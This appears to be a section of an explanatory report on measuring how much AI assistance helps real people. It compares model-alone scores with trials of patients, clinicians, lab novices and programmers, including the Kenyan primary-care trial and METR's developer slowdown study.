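| Model alone | The model gets a complete written case | What the model can do with all the facts | Whether people would supply those facts or follow the answer |
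| People with set cases | Participants solve the researchers' cases with or without AI | Whether people can use what the model knows | People's own problems, stakes and experience |
| People with their own work | Workers or patients use AI for real tasks | Whether access to AI changes real results | Often, why it did or did not |

Even at the first level, a model's score can depend on the answer format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports how six models judged the urgency of 60 written medical cases. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an acceptable answer 85.8 percent of the time with the original prompts and 76.7 percent with a different answer format. Three other models' scores changed by less than one point.

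### Medical advice from a chatbot

The best-known comparison of the first two levels is a randomized study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in 2026 but run with three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). About 1,300 British adults read medical scenarios written by doctors and imagined being the patient. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

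*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a trial in which the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9 percent of scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the group without the models.

The transcripts show that information got lost in two places. Models tested alone had received the whole scenario, but participants often left out important details, especially in their first message. The model still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70 percent of conversations, about 25 percentage points below the rate for models alone. The rate fell by at least another 35 points between the model's reply and the participant's final answer. Models usually suggested several conditions, and participants often picked the wrong ones.

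In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop largely to the incomplete or inaccurate information laypeople provide. The transcripts suggest this is only part of the explanation, and perhaps the smaller part. A model could recover the missing details by asking better questions, but people would still have to recognize the right answer in its reply.

Newer models do not always ask questions before giving advice. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scripted patient messages for four cases, each beginning with a vague complaint. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply already included self-care advice. In one case, a patient who thought he had food poisoning had diabetes and had skipped his insulin, but none of the three models initially asked about long-term illnesses or medication.

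A short system prompt telling the models to ask the most important questions first reduced the instances of early advice from 9 to none. But even with this prompt, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medication in its first reply. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and no real patients took part. The fixed scripts also revealed the decisive facts later, whether or not the model asked for them, so Hua and colleagues reran some cases with a simulated patient who answered only the questions asked.

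Breda and colleagues tested whether follow-up questions make a chatbot's diagnoses more accurate when people describe their own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app talked to one of five randomly assigned versions of a Google chatbot. In the basic version the user led the conversation, while the other four asked follow-up questions. The researchers counted the chatbot as correct if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The versions with follow-up questions were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the basic one. A list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

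This is good evidence that a chatbot should interview people before it suggests a diagnosis. However, only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and the study measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it, which is the step where many of Bean's participants had failed. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any version was better than a web search.

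*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which a chatbot helped 802 Americans prepare for a medical appointment. This trial, too, found a greater benefit when the chatbot followed a structured sequence of steps. Clinicians' and participants' ratings were not significantly correlated, so researchers who collect only one kind may miss what the other would show. None of these newer studies repeats Bean's comparison of a model alone, people using it and people without it.

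AI can also help people a great deal with prepared cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Students with the model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. For one disease, 85.3 percent of the students with the model were right, and none of those without it were.

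The pilot trial in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* found no such benefit. Student teams with a language model made decisions about simulated injuries no faster or more accurately than teams without one. They also talked to each other less and often left the decision to the AI. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with AI chose a wrong answer. Medical students probably know better than laypeople which symptoms to mention, which may explain part of the success in rheumatology. In the trauma exercise, reading the model's answers also took attention away from the team.

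### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Bean and colleagues tried to predict how much of a model's knowledge is lost when people use it, without recruiting anyone, by having language models play the patients. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions about 61 percent of the time, far more often than the real participants. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have seen some loss compared with the model alone but missed nearly half of it.

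Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a similar problem in customer service. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers with the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, and the same AI agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 percent with some of the best.

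The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, while a person might write only that she needed help with a return. They were also more patient and polite. About 49 percent of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, compared with 15 percent of people's, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent of people's.

More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the task instructions. Simulated results are therefore not always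 better than real ones, so researchers can't correct them by subtracting a standard amount.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results from comparing simulated and real users in 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When simulators received profiles of real users, including their background and writing style, the simulators' ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

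These results are compatible, because a simulator can rank assistants correctly and still get their success rates wrong. Suppose three assistants succeed with 50, 60 and 70 percent of real users, but with 70, 80 and 90 percent of simulated ones. The order is the same, but each simulated rate is 20 points too high. A company could still use the simulator to pick the best assistant, but a hospital that requires 85 percent success would approve the third one, which fails with 30 percent of patients.

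Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many systems, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. This is sensible, but their human participants were also playing a role. People who have actually missed a flight may be less patient, or know details that a task description leaves out.

### A trial in ordinary clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI help during real appointments at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial included 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers gave 52 of them, chosen at random, an assistant running on GPT-4o, while the other 51 used the same electronic records without it.

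The assistant read what the officer typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Officers did not have to write a question, which removed one obstacle Bean's participants faced. They could follow or ignore the advice, as in ordinary use. The researchers randomized officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the AI in one appointment might use it in the next.

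The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

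The adjusted estimate probably has the opposite sign because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without it. Randomizing 103 officers balances the groups less reliably than randomizing 9,691 patients would. The trial's results make a large effect on treatment failure unlikely, but a modest benefit is still possible.

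Independent doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 appointments and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had access to AI. The AI may have improved officers' thinking, but officers could also copy its suggestions into their notes, so better notes do not necessarily mean better care.

The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. They judged about 92 percent of the advice to be safe and appropriate or mostly so. Officers followed it completely in about 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The doctors thought the officer's decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Here too, much of the model's knowledge did not reach patients, even though the users were trained professionals.

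Measuring real outcomes also requires very large samples when failures are rare. The trial's planned size was enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent. To detect modest changes in deaths or hospital stays, the researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients. An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and also found no significant difference in the outcomes patients reported.

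### Novices in a real laboratory

Some researchers want to know whether AI would help inexperienced people do difficult biology, because people could use the same skills to cause harm. Models score well on written biology tests, but a novice may not know what to ask, may miss a wrong answer, or may lack the manual skill to follow a correct one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore had novices work in a real laboratory.

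For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on a set of laboratory tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Only 4 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 without it (6.6 percent) completed the main series of tasks, which is not a significant difference. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

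The realistic setting took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, an average of 37 four-hour sessions each. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. Because so few people finished, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A written test could have included many more people, but it would not have shown whether they could do the work.

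The result is better evidence about the gap between written tests and practical work than about the size of AI's effect. Models with high test scores in mid-2025 did not make most novices competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. The result provides little evidence about later models, which are much more capable, or about users with more practice in working with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for the most advanced systems.

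### Programmers who were slower with AI

The contrast between set tasks and people's own work is clearest in software development. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 96 Google engineers did the same complex task, and AI shortened the time by about 21 percent. In an earlier experiment, programmers built a simple web server, and AI shortened the time by 56 percent.

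METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied experienced programmers doing their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks for which AI was allowed. The developers received $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked.

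The researchers calculated the effect of allowing AI as

average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1.

The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and after the study they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40 percent. Surveying the developers instead of timing them would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion.

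Developers listed their tasks before the random draw, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Studies that count lines of code or submitted changes lack this advantage, because AI can increase both without getting more work done. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some such field experiments found a clear increase in submitted changes, while others found no significant effect.

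The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards. Fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI tool, the code editor Cursor, before the study. Someone new to a small project may benefit more from AI help. Comparing this result with those from the set tasks does not isolate the effect of realism, because the people, tools and years differed too.

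### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results and explained why they are unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
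| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other seven, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15.5, or by 22.5 percent. If she keeps those three tasks out of the study, the measured effect is zero. Random assignment still works for the seven tasks she submitted, but they no longer represent her work as a whole.

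The second experiment had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others did something else while AI agents worked on a task by themselves, so it was hard to tell how long the task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its new estimates are probably too low, but it calls them very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Returning developers went from being 19 percent slower with AI to 18 percent faster, which could reflect better tools, more practice or a different choice of tasks.

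Each alternative METR is considering has a drawback. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from holding any back, but it would also lose the main advantage of the original design. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also make it harder to select tasks to suit the condition, but people who rely on AI would be even less willing to join. A short experiment with high pay might persuade them to work without AI for a few days, but it could not show how people learn to use AI over months.

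### What counts as working without AI

These difficulties raise the question of what AI help should be compared with. The studies in this section give different answers.

| Study | Comparison condition | AI tested | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Whatever people would normally use | Three models from 2024 | 2026 |
| Becker, Rush and colleagues | Usual tools without generative AI, but with search engines | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 |
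| Hong and colleagues | Internet with AI blocked | Leading models of mid-2025 | February 2026 |
| Breda and colleagues | A basic version of the same chatbot | Gemini | May 2026 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Usual electronic records | GPT-4o | June 2026 |

When a study tells its comparison group to use "whatever people would normally use", the comparison shifts as habits change. In 2024 this mostly meant a web search, but today many people would ask a chatbot or read an AI summary above the search results. If a new study gave the same instruction and found a smaller benefit from AI, that might be because the comparison group was using AI too.

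Hong and colleagues blocked AI on every device and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using it occasionally. Blocking AI also creates a situation that may no longer exist outside the study. Comparing people with and without AI is still the right way to find out what it has added to their abilities. A company whose programmers all use AI, however, needs to know whether a new tool is better than the current one, and it can compare the two without asking anyone to stop using AI.

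Using AI may also change how well people work without it. A programmer who has relied on AI for a year may have become slower without it, so a trial that takes it away would overstate how much AI helps compared with someone who had never used it. Agweyu and colleagues raise a related concern that clinicians could lose skills if they rely on automated reasoning. To measure such changes, researchers could test everyone without AI at the start and again some months later, with access randomly assigned in between. This is only possible where many people do not yet use AI.

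People can also benefit more from AI as they learn to use it, but trials rarely last long enough to show how much. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before the study. Over the following weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. More use did not predict more success on the one task where the researchers could test this. Without feedback on how they use the model, people may not learn enough from eight weeks of practice.

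### Trials that finish after the model is out of date

Newer models can become available before a trial's results are published. This happened with Hong and colleagues, who published about six months after their last laboratory session, and with Agweyu and colleagues, who published about eleven months after enrolling their last patient. Models can also change during a trial. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, so the result is an average over different sets of models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their finding as a benchmark for a particular time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

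An old trial is still useful if it shows where the help failed. If the model gave wrong answers, a better model may solve the problem, and researchers can check this quickly by testing the new model alone. If people left out symptoms, the new model has to ask for them, which researchers can test first with scripted patients and then with a small number of real ones. If people received good advice but did not follow it, as happened with many of the Kenyan officers, a more knowledgeable model may change very little. The other steps for judging transfer from the previous section also apply.

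Organizations that already use AI could also run a trial with each regular update. For example, whenever a clinic network adopts a new model, it could give the model to a random half of its clinicians and leave the others on the old one for two months. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the network would measure the same outcomes each time. These trials would measure the effect of each update, but not of AI as a whole. If each update brings only a small improvement, even a large network might have to combine several trials to detect it.
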